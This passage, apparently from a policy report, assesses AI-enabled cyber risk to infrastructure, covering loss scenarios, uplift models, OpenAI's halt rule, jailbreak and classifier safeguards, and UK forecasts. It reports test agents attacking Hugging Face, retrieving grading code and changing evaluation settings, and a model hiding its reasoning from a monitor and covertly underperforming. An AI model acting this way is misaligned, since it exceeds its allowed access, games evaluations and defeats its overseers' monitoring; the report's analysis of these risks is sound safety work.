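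A second scenario, an attack on payments, begins when hackers insert malicious code into software that financial firms use to confirm transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Lloyd's of London*. Lloyd's gives no figure for deaths but estimates a global loss of $3.5 trillion over five years, averaged across three levels of severity that range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Much of the loss comes from businesses that cannot operate without payments and from a fall in consumer confidence, rather than from banks.

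Lloyd's multiplies the average loss by its probability to get an expected loss of $140 billion, which implies a 4 per cent chance of such an attack, though the period is unclear. Claims Journal (2023) reports that the mildest version has a 3.32 per cent chance of happening within five years, but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event. These conflict, because a 1-in-30-year event has a chance of about 3.32 per cent each year and about 16 per cent over five years. It would be worth checking which Lloyd's meant before using the figure. Lloyd's also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its members sell cyber insurance.

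| Event or scenario | Loss | Deaths | More than 50 people or $1 billion? | OpenAI's severe harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit theft, 2025 | $1.5 billion | None known | Yes | No |
| Blackout, 2003 | $4–10 billion in the US | About 90 in New York City | Yes | No |
| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion | None confirmed | Yes | No |
| Texas, 2021 | $80–130 billion | At least 246 | Yes | No |
| Lloyd's cloud outage, extreme version | $53 billion on average | No estimate | Only if lost business counts | No |
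| Lloyd's blackout | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | A rise, with no number | Yes | Yes |
| Lloyd's payments attack | $2.2–16 trillion | No estimate | Probably | Yes |

The fourth column is based only on the amount of harm, because the 2003 blackout and the Texas storm were not attacks and the state laws also require a model's involvement. The cloud scenario comes from Intelligent Insurer's *Big cyber attack could cost $53bn in economic losses, Lloyd's warns*, which gives a range of $15 billion to $121 billion for the same event.

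No real event in the table meets OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, and the two scenarios that do are hypothetical. The mildest version of the blackout scenario meets it only narrowly, if "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. If the outage were somewhat shorter, its cost would fall below the threshold, though the deaths might still qualify. A threat model that covered only severe harm would therefore leave out disasters on the scale of NotPetya or the 2003 blackout, which have happened and are much better documented.

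### Turning test scores into risk

A loss scenario describes a successful attack but does not show how much a particular AI model contributes to it. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risk, and outside specialists tried to estimate that contribution in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state.

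One of SaferAI's models covers ransomware attacks on small companies. For the baseline without AI, SaferAI estimates that ten criminal gangs each make 200 attempts a year, succeed 6.4 per cent of the time, and cause about $0.8 million of damage per success. That gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of damage a year.

The success rate is the product of the chances of success at each stage. SaferAI takes the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another.

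To estimate uplift, SaferAI asked nine cybersecurity specialists how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. The specialists answered, discussed their reasons and answered again. They gave a range for each estimate, and a computer drew many combinations of values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

Getting specialists' estimates for one scenario, on ransomware, took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the specialists' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower, so the results for the other scenarios may be too low.

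The models suggest that the best AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. They suggest a decrease for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. These decreases are partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the highest values and lowered the average.

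The most useful finding is that the hardest stage of an attack can change. Without AI, the ransomware gangs fail more often at gaining higher privileges on a machine than at moving to other machines, but with the AI of late 2025 the reverse is true. An evaluator who keeps testing the ability to gain privileges would then be measuring a skill that is no longer the bottleneck.

SaferAI warns against using its exact numbers for decisions, and they are especially weak for the top tier of a safety framework. In the larger of its two scenarios about power companies, a million or so customers lose power and the damage runs to billions of dollars, but the attackers hold back to avoid retaliation. Even a complete success would therefore fall far short of severe harm. The method also works poorly for attacks that have never happened, because multiplying a baseline of zero by any amount of uplift still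 gives zero.

The tests are out of date too. The best models at the time solved 55 per cent of the problems in one benchmark and 12.5 per cent in the other. SaferAI also estimated the risk from a hypothetical model that could solve every problem in both. That estimate is probably a better guide to a model like Astra, but it is also the one the specialists were least certain about.

A critic in the comments on SaferAI's summary doubts that this much detail helps. He would show experts the AI model and ask them directly how much damage it will do, because multiplying separate estimates leaves out how they affect each other. For example, if an attack is very profitable, more criminals will try it and victims will spend more on defence. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that separate estimates show where the experts disagree. It concedes that the biggest drawback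 of its risk models is probably that they are static, and hopes to use both methods in future. That would be sensible, since a large gap between the two answers would show that one of them had left something out.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measure the cost of an attack to the attacker instead of the harm it causes. They reviewed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven typical kinds of attack. They then used records of real break-ins and interviews with experts to find the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or skill. They argue that a model is most dangerous where it makes one of these demanding stages easy. They compare the approach to measuring inflation, with evaluators tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks as models improve.

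When tested with this method, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges. It did best at avoiding detection and covering its tracks (40 per cent) and worst at exploiting flaws (about 6 per cent). Astra has the opposite profile in Irregular's tests. The comparison is rough because the two sets of challenges differ, but it is another reason to repeat the bottleneck analysis for each new model.

The framework helps an assessor decide which abilities to test, and it applies to a wide range of attacks. But none of the seven is an attack on industrial equipment, and a fall in an attacker's costs doesn't measure how many people would lose power. An assessor could use the framework to choose tests and a method like SaferAI's to estimate the consequences.

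### A worked example

The following numbers are all invented. Suppose that hostile groups make two attempts a year to black out a large region for weeks, and that a success would cost $250 billion. An attempt has five stages:

| Stage | Chance of success without the model |
|---|---|
| Break into enough power companies | 50% |
| Reach their control systems | 40% |
| Learn how to cause a lasting disruption | 20% |
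| Stay hidden until all the attacks are ready | 10% |
| Keep the grid from recovering for weeks | 5% |

Multiplying the five chances gives 0.02 per cent, or one success in 5,000 attempts. At two attempts a year, that averages one success every 2,500 years. The expected loss is $100 million a year ($250 billion divided by 2,500).

Now suppose that a model makes some of the stages certain to succeed and changes nothing else:

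| What the model makes certain | Success per attempt | Average time between successes | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 5,000 | 2,500 years | $100 million |
| Breaking in | 1 in 2,500 | 1,250 years | $200 million |
| Learning how to cause a lasting disruption | 1 in 1,000 | 500 years | $500 million |
| Everything except preventing recovery | 1 in 20 | 10 years | $25 billion |

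A model that ensures only that the break-in succeeds doubles the risk, because attackers already succeeded at that stage half the time. Ensuring success at four stages increases the risk 250-fold, and almost all the remaining protection then comes from the grid's ability to recover.

The expected loss in the bottom row depends heavily on the estimate for that last stage. If the true chance of preventing recovery is 0.5 per cent instead of 5, the expected loss falls to $2.5 billion a year, and if it is 20 per cent, the loss rises to $100 billion. Testing the model would not settle which figure is right, so the assessor would learn more from engineers who know how quickly the grid can restart.

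The example also treats the number of attempts as fixed. Better odds might attract more attempts, but governments and power companies would respond to a first success, which would change the example's other assumptions.

All four rows describe an equally severe event, so a developer can't use a severity threshold to decide which of them is acceptable. Someone also has to set a limit on probability. SaferAI points to nuclear power, where the US regulator uses a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per reactor every 10,000 years. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but gives no comparable number. A developer could at least publish the range of probabilities it considered and say which stage it relies on most.

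### Does automation lead to catastrophe?

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe usually begin with the cost of an attack. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, puts this at as little as $50 to $100 and expects falling costs to let less sophisticated attackers take part. Rodriguez and colleagues make a similar argument about skill. Finding an unknown flaw could take an expert months, which limited advanced attacks to well-funded groups. That barrier largely disappears if a model does the work in hours.

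More attacks do not necessarily add up to severe harm. If each successful ransomware attack causes $0.8 million of damage, it would take 250,000 a year to cause $200 billion, about 2,000 times SaferAI's baseline for that scenario. A much smaller proportional increase could be enough across all cybercrime, which already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year according to an estimate SaferAI cites. If that estimate is right, a model that doubled the total would cause severe harm without any single disaster. OpenAI's High threshold is meant for this danger.

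A single catastrophe is harder to bring about. Sceptics can cite the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer's theory that attackers must trade off speed, intensity and control. In a 2021 article, he found that this trade-off limited the value of all five major disruptive operations he studied in Ukraine. One of them, NotPetya, spread fast and did immense damage, but its makers could not contain it, and it even hit companies in Russia.

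That case supports Maschmeyer's theory but offers little reassurance about harm. He mainly asks whether cyber operations are useful to the states that launch them, whereas a threat model has to include damage to anyone. NotPetya may have been a poor policy tool, but it still cost the world $10 billion. An attacker who doesn't care about control can give it up for more speed and intensity.

A sceptic can answer that losing control also makes an attack less likely to achieve a particular effect. A program that spreads blindly might wipe millions of office computers and never reach the equipment that supplies a city's power. Defenders everywhere would also notice it immediately and start to block it. This is a good argument that a deliberate blackout lasting weeks is unlikely. It is much weaker for a worm that attacks widely used software, because the worm does its damage on the office computers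 themselves.

The two sides also disagree about how far automation can weaken the trade-off. Running many copies of a model would ease the shortage of skilled labour, but Astra's mediocre results on evasion support the sceptics for now. SaferAI's risk models also give the sceptics some support, since the number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause of increased risk in any of them. The simulated experts expected the police and a lack of infrastructure to hold attackers back. But they were judging AI models from 2025 that assisted human criminals, and an attack that a model runs by itself needs fewer people for the police to catch.

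Maschmeyer's argument is convincing for attacks that have to reach many industrial sites at a chosen moment. Those who worry about scale have a stronger case on total damage and on attacks through shared software. NotPetya would have had to be about 20 times as costly to reach $200 billion. A worm using several unknown flaws could conceivably cause that much damage, which makes OpenAI's "wormable" scenario the most plausible of its three routes to severe harm.

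### Motive, deterrence and defence

The states best able to attack a power grid have reasons not to, since they fear retaliation and their own economies depend on the same banks and suppliers. This restraint, which SaferAI builds into its grid scenarios, may explain the lack of a major attack as well as any technical obstacle does. Criminals also have a reason to hold back, since they need victims who can pay.

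Neither reason applies to someone who wants destruction for its own sake. Such people have rarely had the skill for a complex attack, but a capable model could provide it. Deterrence would also fail against a model that attacked without being asked, since there would be no government to threaten. Even a state may take more risks if it expects to escape blame. It might expect this after an attack like the one on Poland, where investigators still disagree about who was responsible.

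Sceptics reply that very few people want mass destruction, and that fewer still would choose a cyberattack to achieve it. That is probably true, and it justifies a low estimate of the number of attempts, but not an estimate of zero. In the bottom row of the worked example, a single determined group that made one attempt every ten years would still succeed about once in 200 years.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. A software company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, and one patch can protect every customer who installs it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts a "discovery boom" as models uncover flaws that have built up over years. It warns that this could be dangerous if repairs can't keep up, because once a patch makes a flaw public, attackers can exploit it at the thousands of organisations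 that have yet to install the patch.

How much defenders gain therefore depends on how quickly they install patches. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software makers use a model to find and fix 90 per cent of the flaws that attackers would have used. If 95 per cent of banks install the patches within a month, about 86 per cent of those flaws are removed across banks. If only 20 per cent of water utilities do so, 18 per cent are removed across utilities. The same model could make banks safer and leave most utilities more exposed than before, because attackers would now know where to look.

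SaferAI's researchers assume in their models that defences stay as they are, because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders, especially at small utilities. This assumption probably overstates the risk to organisations that patch quickly. An assessor should therefore estimate the benefit to defenders separately for each sector, and count only the patches that organisations are likely to install before an attack.

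## Deciding on development, safeguards and release

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold, even long before release, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The wording implies that OpenAI had no such standard when it wrote the rule in 2025. The company was still working out its new security requirements in August 2026, when Astra was already in training.

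### Did OpenAI keep its halt rule?

OpenAI described its decisions in a series of notices, including OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | Stopped running its leading models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet, and paused some frontier training for two weeks |
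| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

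In OpenAI's defence, the rule applies to a model that has reached Critical, and the company acted 25 days before it made that finding. On 7 August, OpenAI listed the controls it now required, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of the model and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It stopped work that did not meet them. Astra was delayed, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

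The first objection is that Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow development, which is a weaker demand than halting it. Some Astra training and evaluation continued throughout August because it met the new requirements, but on 18 August OpenAI said only that it had defined those requirements and "started implementing" them. The two-week pause is also weak evidence that OpenAI followed the rule, since the company began the pause in response to the break-in.

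OpenAI says the run it restarted on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical, was for future versions of Astra. The restart was consistent with the rule if the Critical standard was complete by then. Outsiders can't tell whether it was, because OpenAI has published a summary of its controls but not the full standard.

OpenAI probably complied with the rule as written, but only because a company that decides when a model has reached Critical can finish its safeguards first and make the finding afterwards. A stronger rule would apply from the day the developer can't rule out Critical ability. It would also refer to a standard written in advance and list the work that may continue, such as safety testing. OpenAI could make these changes when it revises the framework to cover training and deployment together, as it has said it will.

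### The layers of protection against misuse

Astra's own refusals are the first safeguard a public user encounters. OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on the same fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them and Sol refused 59 per cent. The comparison favours Astra because the AI models that wrote the prompts were trying to get past the restrictions of earlier GPT models. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise them.

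An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59 per cent. But real attempts are not independent, and the other safeguards could detect repeated failures.

The second layer consists of classifiers, separate programs that check a conversation. A fast classifier looks for cyber topics and passes relevant messages to a slower reasoning model, which blocks high-risk answers. For riskier uses, another classifier monitors Astra's internal activity. If Astra seems about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the answer until a further check clears or blocks it. For users without vetted access, the system also blocks large-scale searches for vulnerabilities and the development of chained exploits, even though both have legitimate uses.

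OpenAI attacked these two layers together, spending an estimated 200,000 GPU hours on one part of the work alone. Jailbreaks from earlier models no longer produced working exploits, and four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. The company says it has addressed these, but accepts that some widely reusable jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. A threat model should therefore estimate how long an attacker would need to find one and how long it would keep working.

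The third layer deals with accounts. Repeated attempts to chain exploits can lead to a closer review, tighter limits or a ban. For accounts that seem risky, OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter setting in which it refuses most requests that could serve either defense or attack. An attacker can respond by spreading the work across many accounts. Businesses that build products on Astra can label each request with an identifier for the end user, but if a business doesn't, an attacker among its customers is harder to single out.

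### Vetted access for defenders

These restrictions also block legitimate work. In one test, the public version of Astra completed only 2.4 per cent of requests to write proof-of-concept exploits for defensive purposes. A security team may need such an exploit to find out whether a flaw is dangerous enough to fix immediately.

OpenAI's answer is Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders, which it extended to two access tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Through one tier, Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92 per cent of the same exploit requests and 76.9 per cent of requests for simulated attacks on a client's systems, up from 7.4 per cent. OpenAI reports that it still completed only 3.5 per cent of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

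Some specialised models have fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI introduced for vetted defenders in August, answered 95 per cent of advanced requests. Because the model refuses so little, preventing misuse depends mainly on vetting its users. OpenAI rated the model High rather than Critical. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered it to a small number of approved customers because misuse could greatly increase cyberattacks. OpenAI trained it to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

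*Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* describes the conditions for joining Daybreak: identity checks, continuous monitoring, a binding user agreement and, since 1 September, a hardware security key. The key makes it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password, but it doesn't stop an approved user from misusing the model, so monitoring has to cover trusted users too.

There is good reason to put the strictest limits on models' ability to write exploits. Stanislav Fort, who runs the security company Aisle, told Axios (*OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use*, 2026) that restricting a release makes more sense if the worry is that a model can write new exploits than if the worry is that it can find bugs. Widely available models could already find some bugs when he said this in April, so restricting that ability would have held back defenders without denying much to attackers.

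### What the safeguards would stop

OpenAI's safeguards are best suited to attacks in which someone has to ask for an exploit. Many steps in the infrastructure scenarios look like ordinary work. No sensible safeguard would refuse to proofread a payment order, for example, though that would have helped the thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank. The following table is a judgement based on what earlier attackers needed:

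| Scenario | Where the safeguards help most | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A worm in common software | Refusals and classifiers, because the attacker needs new exploits | One successful jailbreak, since the finished worm needs no more help from the model |
| A long regional blackout | Account reviews, because preparing many intrusions takes time | Questions about stolen engineering documents that look like maintenance |
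| Disruption of weak water utilities | Refusals of openly hostile requests | Simple attacks that need no advanced model |
| Thefts from several banks | Classifiers that block exploits and malware | Help with payment messages, translation and paperwork |
| An attack through a shared supplier | Vetting and monitoring of security companies | A trusted employee at the supplier |

OpenAI's tests reflect the same emphasis. When an outside tester finds a cyber jailbreak, OpenAI uses ExploitBench to measure how much of Astra's ability the jailbreak preserves. This is a sensible measure for the worm scenario, but a jailbreak that got Astra to plan how to disrupt a pumping station might not affect the score. OpenAI should add a simulated plant to this process so that its evidence also covers the infrastructure scenario.

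None of these layers would stop someone who stole the model and ran it elsewhere, so OpenAI encrypts Astra's saved versions and limits who can use them. This protection has to withstand the well-resourced groups most able to attack a power grid, because they have the strongest reason to steal a model that refuses their requests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Unauthorised action by a model became a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI ran ExploitGym with agents that were supposed to be isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test awarded points, rather than to steal the answers. Five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers,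 changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

The agents broke into another company because something there seemed useful for their task. A model could likewise disrupt a utility without intending to harm its customers. An assessor is more likely to face that case than a model that wants to cause a blackout.

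OpenAI believes the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the break-in. This is somewhat reassuring about the public product, but it also suggests that the company protected its own test less well. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

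Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs. It then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. For Astra, it monitors all tool use. It also strengthened the isolation of its research computers, so that breaking one barrier should not be enough to reach the internet. Monitoring increases the computing needed for the work it covers by roughly 20 per cent.

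The speed of monitoring matters as much as its coverage. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour would be soon enough to interrupt an attack like the one on AISI's hardest simulated network, which took a later version of Astra more than five hours at its fastest. It could be too late for a water utility with an exposed controller, because an attacker can change a password in moments. To protect such targets, a model in training must be unable to reach outside networks.

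### Does Astra behave better?

OpenAI also tries to make its models less inclined to exceed the limits of their assigned tasks. It tested this by adding a second, forbidden target to the system surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. At its highest reasoning effort, Sol made a serious attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of attempts. OpenAI observed no such attack by Astra, even though Astra solved the assigned task only 1.3 per cent of the time and so had a strong incentive to cheat.

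This is a large improvement, but the test used only two forbidden services in one kind of task. In a different test, Astra tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 64 per cent for Sol. These were mostly low-stakes situations. Astra's unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations are more worrying. Developers shouldn't assume that good behaviour in one setting carries over to others.

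Astra may also detect when it is being tested. In simulated office coding work, its written reasoning showed signs of this in 8.83 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.56 per cent for Sol. A model that behaves well partly because it detects a test could behave worse in ordinary use.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) points out that OpenAI found Astra more capable and better aligned than Sol but, under some conditions, harder to monitor through its written reasoning, which is an unusual combination. In one experiment, OpenAI ordered Astra to attack a forbidden target and told it that a monitor could see only its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less, and some successful attacks left no written reasoning at all. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every one, which is a strong reason to monitor a model's actions as well as its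 reasoning.

Monitoring a model's actions does little to reveal deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on coding tasks and conceal it, the first stage of the production monitor caught only 2.1 per cent of cases. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. This matters for future decisions because a developer relies on test results to decide whether the halt rule applies. Astra had already shown Critical ability in tests, so underperformance could only have hidden how far beyond the threshold it was.

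Customers get a version of the same monitoring. It runs alongside Astra's work and can pause a task, but harmful actions may happen before it does. With one type of access for software developers, OpenAI can't link separate requests into a complete record or pause the work automatically. Models with Critical cyber capability should not be able to use powerful tools through such an interface until the AI developer can stop them there too.

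### Restricting a model or publishing it

Other developers have made quite different choices about models with strong hacking skills:

| Model | Who can use it | Main protection against misuse | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | The public, with limits on cyber work | Refusals, classifiers and account limits | Yes |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber | At launch, a few approved customers | Vetting and monitoring | Yes |
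| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | Vetting | Yes |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone who downloads it | Removal of attack material from training | No |

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including technology companies that used it to find and repair flaws. This keeps members of the public from jailbreaking the model, but defenders outside the group have to wait for others to fix their software. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes OpenAI's programme as a more open alternative that still controls access carefully.

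OpenAI has argued for wider access partly because it expects restrictions to give defenders little extra time. Its cybersecurity plan says that advanced cyber capability is unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long, and its *Trusted access for cyber* predicts many capable models, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access, but the evidence broadly supports the argument. If downloadable models stayed four to seven months behind the leaders, as AISI estimated, restricting a model in April would give defenders until some time between August and November.

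That is little time for utilities, which install patches slowly, so they need direct help. After the attacks on US water systems, OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use of its models, along with technical assistance. Staff used the models to check settings and develop patches without interrupting the water supply.

Restricting access to a first Critical model and then widening it in stages is the better default. Makers of widely used software should have time to fix the vulnerabilities the model finds before the public can use it. OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, but it released the model itself 27 days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, which meant relying heavily on new safeguards.

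Moonshot, a Chinese developer, planned to let anyone download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not rely on account limits or monitoring. Because users can remove a downloaded model's refusals, the company tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by leaving cyberattack material out of its training data. This reduced the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

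This is probably because much of hacking is general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at other tasks. Someone who downloads the model could also train it on the material that was filtered out. Filtering is still worthwhile because it makes an attacker do more work, but on this evidence it would not make a Critical model safe to publish.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) dates the public release of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, to 4 November. Moonshot can no longer recall them if someone discovers a dangerous use. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should therefore test the most dangerous version an attacker could make from them, with the refusals removed and the missing material restored. If that version might be Critical, the developer should keep the weights private.

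## How governments check and assess the danger

OpenAI defined the threshold that Astra reached, ran many of the tests itself and judged its own safeguards sufficient. Governments can check such a judgement from outside. They have classified intelligence about attackers, can contact the utilities and banks that attackers target, and don't profit when a model goes on sale.

### What an outside check adds

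Britain's NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, bases its forecasts on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. Its newest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, describes the same method and looks ahead to 2028. When the government published an earlier forecast in May 2025, a minister called it a declassified intelligence assessment, Tech Monitor reported.

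An AI developer can see what its own users ask for, but it needs an agency such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to count attacks across a country. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that the NCSC linked 200 attacks on British critical infrastructure in early 2026 to hostile states. Figures like this help an assessor estimate how often attacks begin, which no model test can measure. They are less useful for estimating harm. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks and rated only 80 incidents, about 4 per cent, as nationally significant.

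Governments also know more than AI developers about who runs vulnerable equipment. In October 2026, hackers raised the temperature in French supermarkets' refrigeration units, which were old, connected directly to the internet and protected by default passwords. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said the attack did not involve AI. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) reports that the same equipment was in use in Britain and that NCSC staff worked through the night to contact its owners. A developer whose model finds a flaw can usually tell the manufacturer, but it seldom knows which shops or pumping stations use the product.

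Outsiders can't check secret evidence. For example, investigators disagree about who attacked Polish energy sites in December 2025. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that Britain and the EU have since blamed Centre 16 of Russia's FSB. This fits CERT Polska's attribution better than that of ESET and Dragos. The governments may well have intelligence that settles the question.

But the NCSC also says that 500,000 people could have lost power had the attack worked, which is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's findings. CERT Polska reports that roughly that many customers relied on the largest plant for heat, and that losing the wind and solar farms would not have destabilised the grid. The NCSC may know of a further danger, or someone may have misreported a heating figure as an electricity figure. Until the NCSC explains the difference, an assessor should rely on CERT Polska's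 published technical account.

The British government's assessments are independent of AI developers, but not completely, because the government also wants those companies as partners. A minister has asked them to help build national cyber defences, according to The Record, and the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes trials of leading models in the government's own defence. A government that relies on a company's models has some reason to stay on good terms with it. The NCSC's support for the results from AISI's Zero Energy range is also not a second independent finding, because the NCSC reviewed the range's design.

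### Britain's forecast to 2027

The best test of this kind of assessment is whether earlier ones came true. The NCSC's May 2025 forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, expresses likelihood in fixed phrases. British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" for 25 to 35 per cent, "realistic possibility" for 40 to 50, "likely" for 55 to 75, "highly likely" for 80 to 90 and "almost certain" for 95 or more.

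| Forecast of May 2025 | Stated likelihood | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of an intrusion more efficient, so attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | Clear gains in efficiency; weaker evidence of more attacks |
| More groups gain AI-enabled tools for intrusion | Highly likely | Correct: the Monterrey intruder used public models, and anyone can download Kimi K3 |
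| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Hard to judge without knowing how far defences have lagged |
| Fully automated advanced attacks from start to finish | Unlikely | Achieved on a test network without defenders |

The last forecast matters most for OpenAI's Critical threshold. It gave the event a 25 to 35 per cent chance, so a single occurrence would not prove the forecast wrong. It is also debatable whether the event has happened. Astra took over Zero Energy by itself, but nobody was defending that network. The intrusion at Hugging Face was real, but it was one break-in rather than a long campaign.

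The NCSC had less support for its further claim that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop", for which it gave no likelihood. It also expected that only highly capable states would soon be able to make full use of AI in advanced operations, because they had the money, data and expertise to build their own systems. The Zero Energy results suggest that a commercial model with its safeguards off can now do much of this work cheaply. Lack of access to such a model may now be a bigger obstacle than lack of the expertise to build one.

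The agency did warn in the same document that "technical surprise is likely", so threat modelers should not treat a forecast as an upper limit on what models can do. The forecast was only about 18 months old when GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy.

### Two British warnings in a month

In its annual review, published on 3 November 2026, the NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. It also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in cyber operations by then. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that the agency thinks China is probably the best equipped to attack infrastructure this way.

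This is a forecast that an attack will take place, not that it will black out a region. A ransomware attack on one hospital's computers could make the forecast come true. If the chance of such an attack is 85 per cent and, to use an invented figure, one attack in 1,000 causes severe harm, the chance that a first attack happens and causes severe harm is less than 0.1 per cent. An assessor who copied "highly likely" into a scenario about a long blackout would greatly overstate the danger.

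The review also found that most successful attacks still began with known flaws, stolen passwords or deceptive messages, and the NCSC expected AI to scale up existing methods more than to find entirely new weaknesses. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want. This supports assessing motive separately from ability in a threat model, since a state that avoids cutting off its rivals' power for fear of retaliation won't necessarily start just because AI has made the attack easier.

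Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a week after the review came out. On 1 December, the NCSC responded with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes at length. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's security standards. It expects such attacks could probably be detected, and warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

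The agency's reading is sensible for a test without defenders, but less precise than the forecasts. "Possible – perhaps likely" isn't one of the fixed phrases, and "a proportion" could mean 5 per cent of networks or 50. The agency could make the claim much more useful by estimating the share for a few kinds of organisation, such as banks, large power companies and small water utilities.

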